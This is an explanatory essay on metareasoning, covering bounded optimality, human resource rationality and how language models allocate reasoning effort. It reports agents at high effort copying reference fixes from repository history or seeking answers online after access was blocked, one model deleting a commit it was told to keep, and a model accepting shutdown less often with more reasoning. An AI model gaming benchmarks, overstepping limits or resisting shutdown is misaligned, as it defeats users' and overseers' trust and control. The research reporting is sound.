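All these methods spend effort on deciding how to spend effort. Finding the ideal amount to spend on that decision would take a further calculation, which would need another to govern it, and so on. Lin describes this as an infinite regress of problems that each take more computation than the last. According to Sezener, perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none in many settings, because an agent with a good reasoner could get the same answer without it, using less computation. Some metareasoning can still do better than either, much as many rough steps often train a neural network better than a few exact ones.

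Horvitz and Breese divide the total time into planning how to solve the problem, solving it, and calculating the best split between the two. They stop the regress by calculating the split with a fixed formula that takes the same short time on every occasion, so no further level is needed to optimise that calculation. Suppose a solver with speed k = 0.1 needs to reach 90% of a full answer's value. If it starts at once, it takes 23 seconds. If each second of planning adds 0.1 to k, the best split in their model is 3.8 seconds of planning and 4.8 of solving, 8.6 in all. If each second of planning adds less than about 0.004, the solver should skip planning.

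However, the formula requires someone to measure, for each kind of problem, how fast the solver works and how much planning speeds it up. If those measurements are wrong, the agent's answer can be wrong even though the calculation is exact.

A learned meta-level policy shifts most of the computation for metareasoning into training. Callaway and colleagues tested this on a simulated emergency in which a manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that the tornado hits hard. A supercomputer simulates one city at a time, and each simulation takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. The learned policy, BMPS, needed only 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next city. Even when the researchers counted each choice as taking 3.6 seconds, BMPS lost at most one simulation over the 24 hours,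 and it led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. An even spread is a weak baseline, but the test shows that metareasoning can improve decisions even after its own computing time is counted.

The comparison leaves out training time, which is worthwhile only if similar decisions recur. How long to train is also an effort decision, but the designer makes it once, instead of the agent making it at every step. The policy may also fail on problems unlike those it trained on. The tornado weights, trained for 20 cities, worked for 10 and 30, but that is a small change. An agent trained on thousands of harmless folders may have learned little about when a check prevents a disaster.

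### Judging the program instead of the choice

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, gave up the demand that an agent reason ideally about each decision. They asked which program a designer should install, and defined the bounded-optimal program as:

l* = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run

**E** is the range of environments the agent may meet, weighted by probability, and V is the average utility the program achieves there. V already reflects any time the program spends on reasoning, at whatever level, which avoids an infinite regress of reasoning about how much to reason. The best program might do no explicit metareasoning. A best program exists because a machine with limited memory can hold only finitely many programs.

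Russell and Subramanian identified the best program for some simple agents. Suppose a machine has three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the deadline is known to be 8 seconds, the best program runs the slowest procedure and gets 0.7. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time and averages 0.21, whereas the 5-second one averages 0.25. The designer doesn't need to know the pattern of deadlines if a faster machine is available. A program that runs the best procedure for a 1-second deadline, then those for 2, 4, 8 seconds and so on, does at least as well as the best specialised program if its machine is four times as fast. If answers lose value steadily over time instead of facing a deadline, the designer must also specify how good an answer must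 be for the program to stop.

Bounded optimality sets a standard without giving a general way to meet it. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that they can't yet identify the best chess program for a computer with eight megabytes of memory. They also leave open how the idea applies to agents that learn as they go, which may have no stable best program. An agent halfway through a task can't use the definition to decide whether its next check is worth making.

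A program that is best on average can also do serious damage in a particular case. Suppose again that destroying live credentials is worth −1,000 and asking the user is worth −0.1. If one old-looking file in 20,000 holds live credentials, and the agent can't tell which without asking, asking prevents an average loss of only 0.05 per file. The bounded-optimal program therefore deletes such files without asking, and about once in 20,000 deletions it destroys live credentials.

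## How people ration thought

Russell and Subramanian devised bounded optimality for computer programs, and psychologists have since applied it to people, whose brains also have limited speed and memory. Lieder (2020) calls the human version resource rationality, which means thinking in whatever way makes the best use of limited time and brainpower.

### From assumptions to a strategy

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this idea into a five-step procedure. The researcher first states the problem that some part of the mind has to solve. The second step lists the mental operations that could solve it and what each one costs. The researcher then derives the best strategy from these assumptions and compares it with what people do. If the two disagree, the last step is to revise the problem or the costs and start again. The best strategy is:

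h* = argmax ( E[u(result)] − E[cost] ), over all strategies h that a brain can carry out

Here u(result) is how good the resulting decision or belief is, and the cost is the time and mental resources that the strategy takes away from other uses. Unlike VOC, which applies to a single computation, this formula rates a whole strategy. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have mostly solved it already, so people can apply simple rules instead of solving it in their heads.

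Satisficing, one rule people use to limit thought, means taking the first option that is good enough. For example, someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5 takes the second, which pays between $5.50 and $9.75, without looking at the other five. In some problems where gathering information takes time or effort, this is the best possible strategy, as long as the person adjusts the standard of "good enough" to the situation.

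The procedure can also show that people spend effort badly. In a common laboratory task, participants judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they try to earn as many points per second as they can. Waiting longer makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers, so there is a best amount of evidence to wait for, and people wait for more than that. They overthink in this task, although research on judgement has often concluded that people think too little.

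### Planning with visible computations

Mental operations are hard to observe, so a team of psychologists designed a task in which mouse clicks stood in for them. The team gave 95 online participants a series of maps, each showing a spider in a web with 16 places. Every place hid a value of −10, −5, +5 or +10 points. Participants had to move the spider three steps and collect the points along the way. Before moving, they could click on places to reveal their values, starting next to the spider and working outwards. They had to wait three seconds after each click.

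Each click represents a computation, and the wait represents the time and effort that computation takes. The researchers could therefore treat the clicking as a meta-level Markov decision process and calculate the best policy.

That policy usually looks further along whichever path seems best so far. Depending on the penalty for each click, it does this with 75% to 100% of its clicks. Participants did it with 81.5% of theirs, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They earned 4.94 points more per web than random clicking would have, and only 0.92 points less than the best policy could earn with the same number of clicks. So they directed their effort well, but the comparison can't establish whether they made the right number of clicks, because nobody knows how much each of them minded waiting three seconds.

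Participants were worse at deciding when to stop. The best policy stops mainly when the leading path is well ahead of the next best, and depends less on how good the leading path is. Participants used both signals but gave the lead far too little weight. Its weight in a statistical model of their stopping decisions was 1.68, against 4.64 for the best policy. Someone who neglects the lead will stop too early when two good paths are close, and go on too long when a mediocre path is clearly the best available.

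In a second experiment, with 298 participants, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses could be. The best policy compares the first places on each path when only those can hold a large value, and follows one path to the end when only the last place can. Participants changed their order of search to match.

In a third experiment, 291 people could click anywhere. When the largest values were at the ends of the paths, participants tended to look there first. When all places were alike, they still preferred to work outwards from the spider. They had already revealed the preceding place for 92.4% of their clicks, compared with 75.5% under the best policy. The habit did little harm, since a policy that only works outwards scores almost as well as the best one.

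These conditions make it easier to plan efficiently. The screen keeps every revealed value in view, so participants don't have to remember them, and they get an immediate score on each of dozens of similar problems. People probably plan less efficiently when they have to remember the map.

### Choosing a strategy and deciding how hard to think

People also have to choose between ways of thinking. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes how Lieder and Griffiths modelled this choice in 2017 as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which an agent sees a situation, picks one option and finds out only how well that option worked. With experience, the agent learns to predict which strategy will suit a new problem from the problem's features, without having to try every strategy or calculate the value of each.

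Oh and Gobet describe a later model that applies the same approach to memory. When someone can't recall a name, they often have a feeling of whether they know it. In the model, this feeling helps determine when to stop searching, and the stronger it is, the longer the search is worth continuing.

*Trading mental effort for confidence in the metacognitive control of value-based decision-making* models how much thought people give to a choice between two items. In the model, people start with a quick, uncertain impression of each item's value to them. More thought makes these impressions more precise and may also shift them up or down. Confidence is the probability that the chosen item is the better one, and the benefit of thinking is the expected gain in confidence multiplied by a weight for the decision's importance. People choose the amount of effort that maximizes this benefit minus a penalty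 for effort.

Suppose someone rates two items at 55 and 50, and each rating has a standard deviation of 10. The higher-rated item has a 64% chance of being better. If thinking halves both standard deviations without changing the ratings, confidence rises to 76%. With ratings of 80 and 50, it would rise only from 98% to almost 100%, so the close choice deserves more effort. The model also predicts that when people put in more effort, they will change their minds more often and their ratings of the two items will move further apart. To test it, the researchers had participants rate items before and after choosing between pairs of them, timed each choice, and asked how confident they were and how much effort they had made. They report a link between effort and both confidence and changes of mind.

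Confidence is a questionable goal. If the ratings and the uncertainty were a hundred times smaller, thinking would raise confidence by the same amount, but a mistake would do a hundredth of the harm. VOC shrinks with the stakes automatically. In this model, only the importance weight can adjust for the stakes, and someone who sets it badly will agonise over trivial choices.

### Teaching people to plan

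A computer can sometimes find a good strategy and teach it to people who lack one. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people’s planning strategies*, built a tutor for a version of the spider task. Each click now cost $1. The first place on a path held a gain or loss of $2 or $4, the second $4 or $8, and the last $24 or $48.

With those values, a single click on a last place increases the value of the chosen path by $18 on average, because half the time it reveals a gain, averaging $36, that the participant can then collect. A click on a first place increases it by only $1.50. The best policy is therefore to check the last places first and, if one shows +48, to take that path without looking at anything else.

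The tutor gave feedback on the planning itself. After each click, it compared that click's value with that of the best one available. A worse click led to a longer forced wait, and the tutor highlighted where the participant should have clicked. It also penalised people for moving the spider too early or too late. One comparison group practised with feedback on their moves alone ("You should have gone left"), and another practised without feedback.

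All groups then took tests without feedback. On the scale below, 0 is the score for picking paths at random and 100 is the score of the best known strategy.

| Test | Feedback on planning | Feedback on moves | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same task | 94.4 | 73.5 | 77.0 |
| Five-step flight planning, directly after training | 74.6 | 57.0 | 57.5 |
| Five-step flight planning, a day after training | 81.2 | 49.0 | 57.6 |
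| Road trip with hotel prices | 52.2 | 48.8 | 43.9 |

In the first test, participants who received feedback on their planning started from the end 97.7% of the time, compared with 66.1% for those who received none. In a statistical analysis, this change accounted for the whole improvement.

The lesson carried over to a larger problem of the same kind and lasted at least a day. It carried over much less well to the road trip, which looked quite different but suited the same strategy. There, the advantage over feedback on moves was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

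Another experiment tested the two parts of the feedback separately. People scored 77.7 with forced waits alone and 71.8 with highlighted places alone, neither reliably different from the 75.8 scored without feedback. With both, people scored 87.5. In this task, at least, penalising badly spent effort did little to improve scores unless people also learned what to do instead.

After the training, people kept using the strategy even in settings where it no longer gave any particular advantage. Callaway and colleagues conclude that the participants had learned a specific strategy but not how to recognise when it applies, and they want this problem solved before anyone uses such tutors outside the laboratory.

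Finding the best strategy also becomes harder as problems grow. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, simplified the search by splitting each problem into picking a destination and then planning how to get there. Demonstrations of the resulting strategies improved people's performance on problems that required planning up to eight steps ahead, whereas earlier methods had not improved it.

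A tutor also depends on its designer's model of the world. *Leveraging Machine Learning to Automatically Derive Robust Planning Strategies from Biased Models* reports that ordinary tutors stopped helping when that model was badly biased, but that a tutor that allowed for errors in the model still improved people's decisions.

### The free cost function

If a researcher can choose the costs freely, almost any behaviour is the best response to some set of costs. The researcher could explain why a person reveals everything, or nothing, by adjusting the assumed cost of clicking. If a person always looks on the left first, the researcher could assume that looking right takes more effort. The last step of the procedure, in which researchers revise the costs after a failed prediction, seems to invite such explanations.

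Lieder and Griffiths reply that researchers must base any assumption about the mind's limits, or about how much time or effort thinking takes, on evidence or test it. They also say that researchers assume people use their resources well in order to narrow down the possible explanations, not to prove people rational, and that the assumption can be useful even if it is only roughly true. They accept that researchers still need a principled way to identify the mind's limits.

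This reply works better for where people direct their effort than for how much effort they make. In the spider experiments, the researchers estimated each participant's cost per click from that person's own behaviour. Because this cost is inferred from how many times the person clicked, it can't show that the number of clicks was right. But adjusting a single cost does little to fit the model to which places a person clicks, or to how the order changes when the large values move. The researchers also tested every model on trials left out when fitting it. The optimal model predicted behaviour better than combinations of simple rules in seven of eight settings, although those combinations had more adjustable parameters.

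The habit of working outwards is a harder case, because the optimal model did not predict it. The researchers added a term for the habit and suggested that people find it tiring to imagine events out of order. That explanation could easily have been made to fit the data, so they tested the term on a new task, in which 93 people planned a road trip and typed in the names of cities to see their hotel prices. The optimal model predicted the searches best when it included the term, but did worse than a simple rule of checking the nearest cities first when it didn't. People broke the habit in 7.2% of their searches, and more often when the benefit was larger. They would do this if breaking the habit took a modest effort, but not if they followed it blindly.

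A stricter test sets the cost in advance, as the tutor experiments did with their $1 fee. Participants who practised without feedback achieved only 77% of the possible gain, and feedback raised this to 94%. Callaway and colleagues say the better strategy did not require people to think harder, so most of the shortfall looks like a failure to discover a good strategy, not a sensible saving of mental effort that the fee left out.

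Researchers can also change how long people wait for each click and predict the effect beforehand. A longer wait should make people click less and keep more closely to the path that looks best. The spider data hint at this, since participants who clicked less did follow the best-looking path more. But those participants may have differed in other ways, so an experiment that varied the wait would be more convincing.

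### What carries over to machines

The method suits AI agents well because the harness can record every tool call, just as an experiment can record every click. An experimenter can also set the penalty for each call instead of guessing how heavily the agent weighs it. For a small task, the experimenter can then derive the best policy and compare it with the agent's log.

The strategies that suit people may not suit machines. Griffiths traces much of human intelligence to three limits: a short life, a single brain with fixed processing power, and no way to copy what one brain has learned into another. Engineers can relax all three for a machine. The fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube, for example, memorise up to a few hundred sequences and need about 50 moves, while a computer with an enormous lookup table never needs more than 20. The human method fits in a short booklet, but that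 is an advantage only for a solver with little memory.

Fatigue and boredom make people abandon a fruitless search even when nobody has set a limit. An agent doesn't get tired or bored, so it can keep searching until the money runs out unless its training leads it to stop or the harness sets a limit.

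## How much language models think, and on what

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer became common after OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and researchers soon found that much of this reasoning was wasted. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked such models for the sum of 2 and 3. On average, the models used 1,953% more tokens than conventional models to reach the same answer. QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model from Alibaba, reached the answer within 39 tokens, then solved the problem twelve more times, once with Roman numerals, for a total of 901 tokens.

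On three sets of mathematics problems, more than 92% of responses that contained the right answer had it in their first solution. Total tokens rose with difficulty, as they should, but the models repeated themselves most on easy problems. On one set, QwQ wrote an average of 3.7 solutions to each easier problem and 3.0 to each harder one.

*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported the opposite fault. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 used 225% more tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, and switched between approaches 418% more often. These figures prove little by themselves, because models fail more often on hard problems, which also take more tokens. So Wang and colleagues gave two other models the correct answer and had them judge whether each abandoned idea could have led to it. The judges found at least one that could have in more than 70% of the wrong answers.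 In one case, QwQ produced such an idea within the first 411 tokens, then wrote about 7,270 more before guessing.

The 70% figure is less reliable than it looks, because the judges wrongly approved about 18% of bad ideas in a validation test. If those errors are independent, a response with ten bad ideas and no good ones has an 87% chance of getting at least one approved. An intervention by Wang and colleagues provides better evidence. When they made QwQ less likely to produce words that signal a change of approach, its accuracy improved without any retraining.

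Agents can also deliberate when they should act. In *The Danger of Overthinking*, Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 4,018 logs of agents trying to fix real software issues. Some agents planned at length and did little. Others issued a chain of actions without waiting to see whether the first had worked, or quit because of a result they had predicted but not observed. A language model gave each log an overthinking score based on these patterns, and agents with higher scores fixed fewer issues. Hard issues could explain both the patterns and the failures. More reasoning still helped overall. OpenAI's o1 fixed 29.1% of the issues at high effort, for $1,400, and 21.0% at low effort, for $400. Running it twice at low effort and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score fixed 27.3% for $800.

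### Hard problems and bad calibration

Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *MetaCtrl* that the right amount of computation depends on both the model and the problem, and changes as the solution develops. A long response is therefore not evidence of a bad meta-level policy. Showing that a policy is bad requires evidence that the same model would have done better on the same problem by using a different amount of computation or using it differently.

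Some problems, such as longer logic puzzles, require more reasoning. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on puzzles about what is in front of or behind what, each in two equivalent wordings. On puzzles of length 1,024, the model answered consistently across the two wordings 78% of the time at low effort, while its consistency remained nearly perfect at medium and high effort.

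*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) separates response length from question difficulty by comparing responses to the same question. Length made almost no difference to accuracy on easy questions and none on questions the model could hardly ever answer. On questions it sometimes got right, accuracy peaked at or slightly below the average length of a correct response and fell for responses that were much shorter or longer. Even when the question is the same, though, a response may be long because it went wrong early. Horvitz and Breese's formula gives a similar pattern, in which the best thinking time rises as problems get harder and then drops to zero.

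Other researchers have looked for the point where a model should have stopped reasoning. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that six open models kept reasoning well past their peak accuracy. By this measure, 41% to 74% of their reasoning was redundant, and continuing lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. More redundancy did not always mean a larger drop in accuracy. Redundancy was highest on the MATH problems, at 79%, but it lowered accuracy there by only 2 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, redundancy was 61% and lowered accuracy by 17 points. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) likewise found that models often reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning.

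Both studies choose the best stopping point in hindsight, using the correct answer, which a model doesn't have while it is working. Stopping at the first correct answer also counts lucky guesses as successes. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the gain from better stopping.

### What newer models have changed

Developers now train models to respond to an effort setting. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to do this. In training Kimi K3, for example, Moonshot penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem. Sun and colleagues point out that such training does not guarantee that a model will do better on any particular problem at a higher setting.

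Four tests each repeated their questions at different settings. *Argo-Bench* (2026) covers data work for businesses, *CaveBench* (2026) covers physical mechanisms seen in images, and *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) covers words whose meaning depends on the sentence. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) requires close inspection of pictures.

| Test | Model | Score at the lowest setting tested | Score at the highest |
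|---|---|---|---|
| Business data | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 59.5 |
| Business data | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| Physical mechanisms | Sol (OpenAI) | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Physical mechanisms | Gemini (Google) | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Word meanings | GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | 84.3 |
| Word meanings | GPT-5.5 | 95.0 | 95.6 |
| Inspecting pictures | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 |

On the business tasks, each increase in effort improved the results of every GPT-6 and Claude model that had an effort setting, so the old worry that longer reasoning is mostly waste doesn't apply to these models on hard work. The benefit of extra effort still varies enormously. GPT-5.5 had almost nothing left to gain on word meanings. On the pictures, its cost per question rose nearly a hundredfold for a gain of eight points, because the models failed to pick out the right visual evidence and more reasoning didn't fix that. Gemini's correct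 answers on physical mechanisms fell from 31 to 16 out of 200 with more effort. *CaveBench* suggests that longer reasoning may bring in more image details, which the model then misreads.

### What a higher setting buys

Users choose an effort setting before they know how much effort a task needs, and they can't tell from a successful run whether a lower setting would have been enough. To find out, Sun and colleagues ran eight models at most of their available settings: GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Claude Sonnet 5, and the open models GLM-5.2, Inkling, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The tasks were 30 competition mathematics problems, 198 GPQA science questions, 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, and 44 software repairs from SWE-Bench Pro.

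Higher effort settings usually solved more tasks. To isolate the cost, Sun and colleagues looked only at tasks that a model solved at every setting, where extra effort couldn't have improved the success rate. Mean costs on these tasks reached up to 42 times their level at the lowest effort. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a software repair cost $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at xhigh. Much of the increase came from rereading, since each model call processes the growing history again. The agent made 28.4 calls at xhigh instead of 14.7, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60.

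Turning reasoning off did not reliably save money. On tasks it always solved, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

These comparisons hold the task and the model fixed, so they are good evidence of poor calibration. The effort setting is partly responsible. A user who picks xhigh has requested more work, and Sun and colleagues find that the setting acts more like a multiplier on computation than an upper limit.

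Some of the extra work was checking. On Terminal-Bench, Claude Sonnet 5's average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 at its lowest reasoning setting to 12.3 at its highest on tasks it solved at both, but only from 4.3 to 5.5 on tasks it failed at both. More checks don't help if they test the wrong thing. In a code repository cleanup task, GLM-5.2 did more checking at max effort than at a lower setting, but only the lower-effort run passed. The max-effort run rewrote the repository's history and removed a commit (a saved change) that it was supposed to preserve.

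Models also failed some tasks that they had solved at a lower effort setting. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh that it had failed at high, and failed eight that it had solved. These failures may be due to chance rather than overthinking, because each agent attempted each task only once per setting. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task at either setting, it will solve the task at the lower setting and fail it at the higher one a quarter of the time. If each of the 13 changes was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur 58% of the time.

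Sun and colleagues checked this on another set of 113 programming tasks. They ran each task four times at each setting and counted it as lost only if all four higher-effort runs failed. Losses still occurred, at rates they call comparable to chance, so the losses don't show that effort harms particular tasks. Still, a user who pays for the top setting can't be sure of solving every task that a cheaper run would have solved.

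The clearest change was in how agents solved the software repairs. The original test environment contained each project's full history, including the later commit that fixed the issue, so an agent could find the answer and copy it. Sun and colleagues then removed the history and blocked most internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's results were:

| | Low | Xhigh |
|---|---|---|
| Read the reference fix in the original environment | 15.9% | 75.0% |
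| Solved the task in the original environment | 61.4% | 77.3% |
| Tried to look up the answer online in the corrected environment | 9.1% | 68.2% |
| Solved the task in the corrected environment | 59.1% | 59.1% |

In one run at xhigh effort, the agent wrote a repair, then searched the history and found the official fix. It replaced its own file with the official version and confirmed that the two matched byte for byte. That run cost $1.00. With no reasoning, the same model had solved the task from the issue and the code for $0.19.

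With the answers removed, GPT-5.6 Sol did no better at xhigh effort than at low. At their highest settings, all eight models solved fewer tasks in the corrected environment, by 11 to 30 percentage points. More effort still helped some of them there. Kimi K3, for example, went from 54.5% at low to 70.5% at max. These rates are rough because there were only 44 tasks. Looking up an existing fix can be sensible in ordinary programming, so the result is weak evidence about rule-breaking, but it does show that a higher setting can change what an agent spends its effort on.

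### Escalating only after a failure

If no fixed setting suits every task, the agent might choose its own. Sun and colleagues showed models each task description and asked them to name the lowest setting at which they would succeed. The models' choices were not consistently better than random ones.

A simple rule called naive laddering worked better. The agent first tries a task at its lowest reasoning setting. If the result fails a correctness check, the agent starts again at the highest setting, and the user pays for both attempts. Compared with always using the highest setting, laddering reduced the median inference cost by 25% on the mathematics problems, 42% on the science questions and 16% on the corrected software repairs. On Terminal-Bench, Kimi K3 solved 84% of tasks instead of 73% and cost 31% less. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost 88% more because so many of its first attempts failed.

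Laddering also matched or beat the highest setting's success rate for every model and test. It could hardly have done otherwise. Sun and colleagues reconstructed the results from runs they had already made, so the ladder kept every success at the lowest setting and added every success at the highest. A fairer rival also gets two attempts. On the 113 programming tasks with repeated runs, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved:

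| First attempt, then retry after failure | Solved | Mean cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 |

Laddering gets most of the benefit of two top-effort attempts for about 63% of the price.

The scheme depends on the check, which in these tests was the benchmark's own verifier. That verifier is far more reliable than anything most users have. If low effort fails on 24% of tasks and the check misses a quarter of those failures, 6% of all tasks end with a wrong result that the agent never retries. The benchmarks also give each retry a fresh copy of the environment, which an agent working on a user's real files doesn't get.

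### Dividing one budget among many questions

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models direct effort where it is worth most. They built exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a point value beside each question, and gave the model one token budget for the whole exam. The model could answer the questions in any order, skip some or return to them later. They then rearranged the questions and changed their point values while keeping everything else the same.

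They tested seven models: versions of Qwen with 7 and 14 billion parameters trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. For each model, they measured how the number of tokens it used on a question correlated with the question's position, difficulty and points. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and +1 or −1 means a perfect one. The last column compares each model's score with its score when it answered each question separately with an equal share of the budget.

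| Questions | Effort and position | Effort and difficulty | Effort and points | Score against an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 | −5.0 points |

Averaged over all exams, the correlation between the effort on a question and its position was −0.34. The models mostly started at the top and worked down, putting less effort into each question as the budget ran out. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on about eight questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash on fewer than five.

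The correlation with difficulty could simply be due to harder problems taking longer. Fan and colleagues think so, because the correlation weakens as the budget gets tighter. A model that has started a hard question carries on with it and has fewer tokens left for the next. The near-zero correlation with points is much stronger evidence of a miscalibrated meta-level policy. Ignoring the points lowers the score little when the budget covers most of the exam, but on the long exams every token spent on a 1-point question was unavailable for a 15-point one. The point values were in the prompt, so the models could have used them without solving anything.

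Fan and colleagues also estimated which questions offered the most points per token, based on how many tokens each model used when it answered them separately with a generous budget. In one set of 10-question exams, the questions the models worked on overlapped 59% with the best choices, the same as expected by chance, and 76% with the questions that came first. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the same model had failed even with the generous budget. Some of that waste is hard to avoid, because a model can't always predict which questions it will fail.

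The two DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower when the exam opened with hard questions worth few points than when the same exam opened with easy questions worth many. They still answered largely in the printed order. Most of the smaller models' scores fell only slightly.

When told to plan their effort, the models worked on more questions but did not match their effort more closely to points. On 20-question exams, the share of questions that the five smaller models worked on rose from 40% to 54%. The correlation between effort and points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Fan and colleagues found the same patterns when they replaced the mathematics with short programming questions.

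The study includes no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the weakest of its models are small and old. Stronger models might read the exam first and pick the valuable questions. The closest evidence on them comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 were poor at choosing their own effort from a task description. That skill is related but doesn't require dividing a budget.

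### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy. One task is to count the fruits in a prompt that mentions an apple and an orange along with irrelevant probabilities or computer code. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these prompts right with no reasoning. As its reasoning budget increased, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and about 80% with the code. Its reasoning included the simple answer but then returned to the distractions.

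In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned longer, it gave less weight to study hours, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. A few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this, which suggests that without them the model had no sound basis for its longer reasoning.

Gema and colleagues studied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled tests, they requested longer or shorter reasoning, so any fall in accuracy can be attributed to the extra reasoning. In the natural tests, they collected five responses to each question and ranked them by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the fruit questions with five distractions fell from 70% in the shortest responses to 30% in the longest, but it didn't fall in the controlled test. On logic puzzles, too, accuracy declined more consistently in the natural tests. Mistakes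 may be making the responses longer in those tests, because a model that has made a mistake keeps writing as it tries to resolve its own contradictions.

The effect is far from universal. Accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, and OpenAI's o3 did better on the fruit questions with code when it reasoned more. The study's models date from 2025 or earlier.

One of the tasks tested self-preservation with questions such as how the model felt about being unplugged. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 60% of its answers with little reasoning and 47% with much more. For o3, acceptance rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. The questions were multiple-choice, and Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its stated preference was real, so the answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

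Long reasoning also goes with inconsistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, put the same questions to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. A model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 0, and one whose errors come entirely from scatter scores 1. Because the measure reflects the type of error rather than the amount, a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

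Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models were more incoherent on questions and tasks where they reasoned or acted for longer. This held for science, programming and AI safety. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting questions by how long models work on them also sorts them by difficulty, so the result may show only that models make less consistent mistakes on hard problems.

They therefore split the responses to each question at the median length. The longer half was still much more incoherent, although the two halves were about equally accurate. But when they gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Extra reasoning that a user requests evidently differs from extra reasoning that a model does on its own, which is better read as a sign of incoherence than as a cause of it.

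Averaging many answers to the same question reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues note that this is impractical for agents acting in the world, because their actions usually can't be undone between runs.

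## When agents stop searching

An agent's search tool can stop being useful without reporting an error. For example, a search engine with an outdated index may return fluent text that has nothing to do with the question. To stop at the right time, the agent has to judge each result, estimate what another search is worth, and act on that estimate. An agent that searches for too long may be failing at any of these steps.

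The estimate should depend heavily on how many useless results have come in a row. Suppose a search tool is equally likely to be working or broken. A broken tool never helps, and a working one returns something useful half the time. After one useless result, there is a 1-in-3 chance that the tool works, so the next search has a 1-in-6 chance of helping. After five useless results in a row, these chances fall to 1 in 33 and 1 in 66. A useful result would show that the tool works, at least for now, so the agent should then restart its count.

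### A search tool that fails silently

In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured judgement, belief and action separately. They gave agents HotpotQA questions, each with a small library of ten paragraphs, two of which held the necessary facts. The agent had eight actions, each of which could be a search, a keyword lookup or its final answer. To make the tool fail, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from other questions' libraries. The tool failed throughout in some runs and worked throughout in others. In the rest, it recovered after one, two or three failures, or began to fail at the third result. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always giving up early or by never giving up.

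After each result, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy whether that result was useful. For three of the models, they also asked in a copy how likely the agent was to succeed if it continued searching and how likely if it answered immediately. The agent never saw these questions, so they couldn't affect what it did next.

The study covered seven agents: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, an open model trained to use a search engine. Wherever the researchers recorded judgements, the agents called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognised a useful paragraph when they first saw one, but Search-R1 called nearly everything useless.

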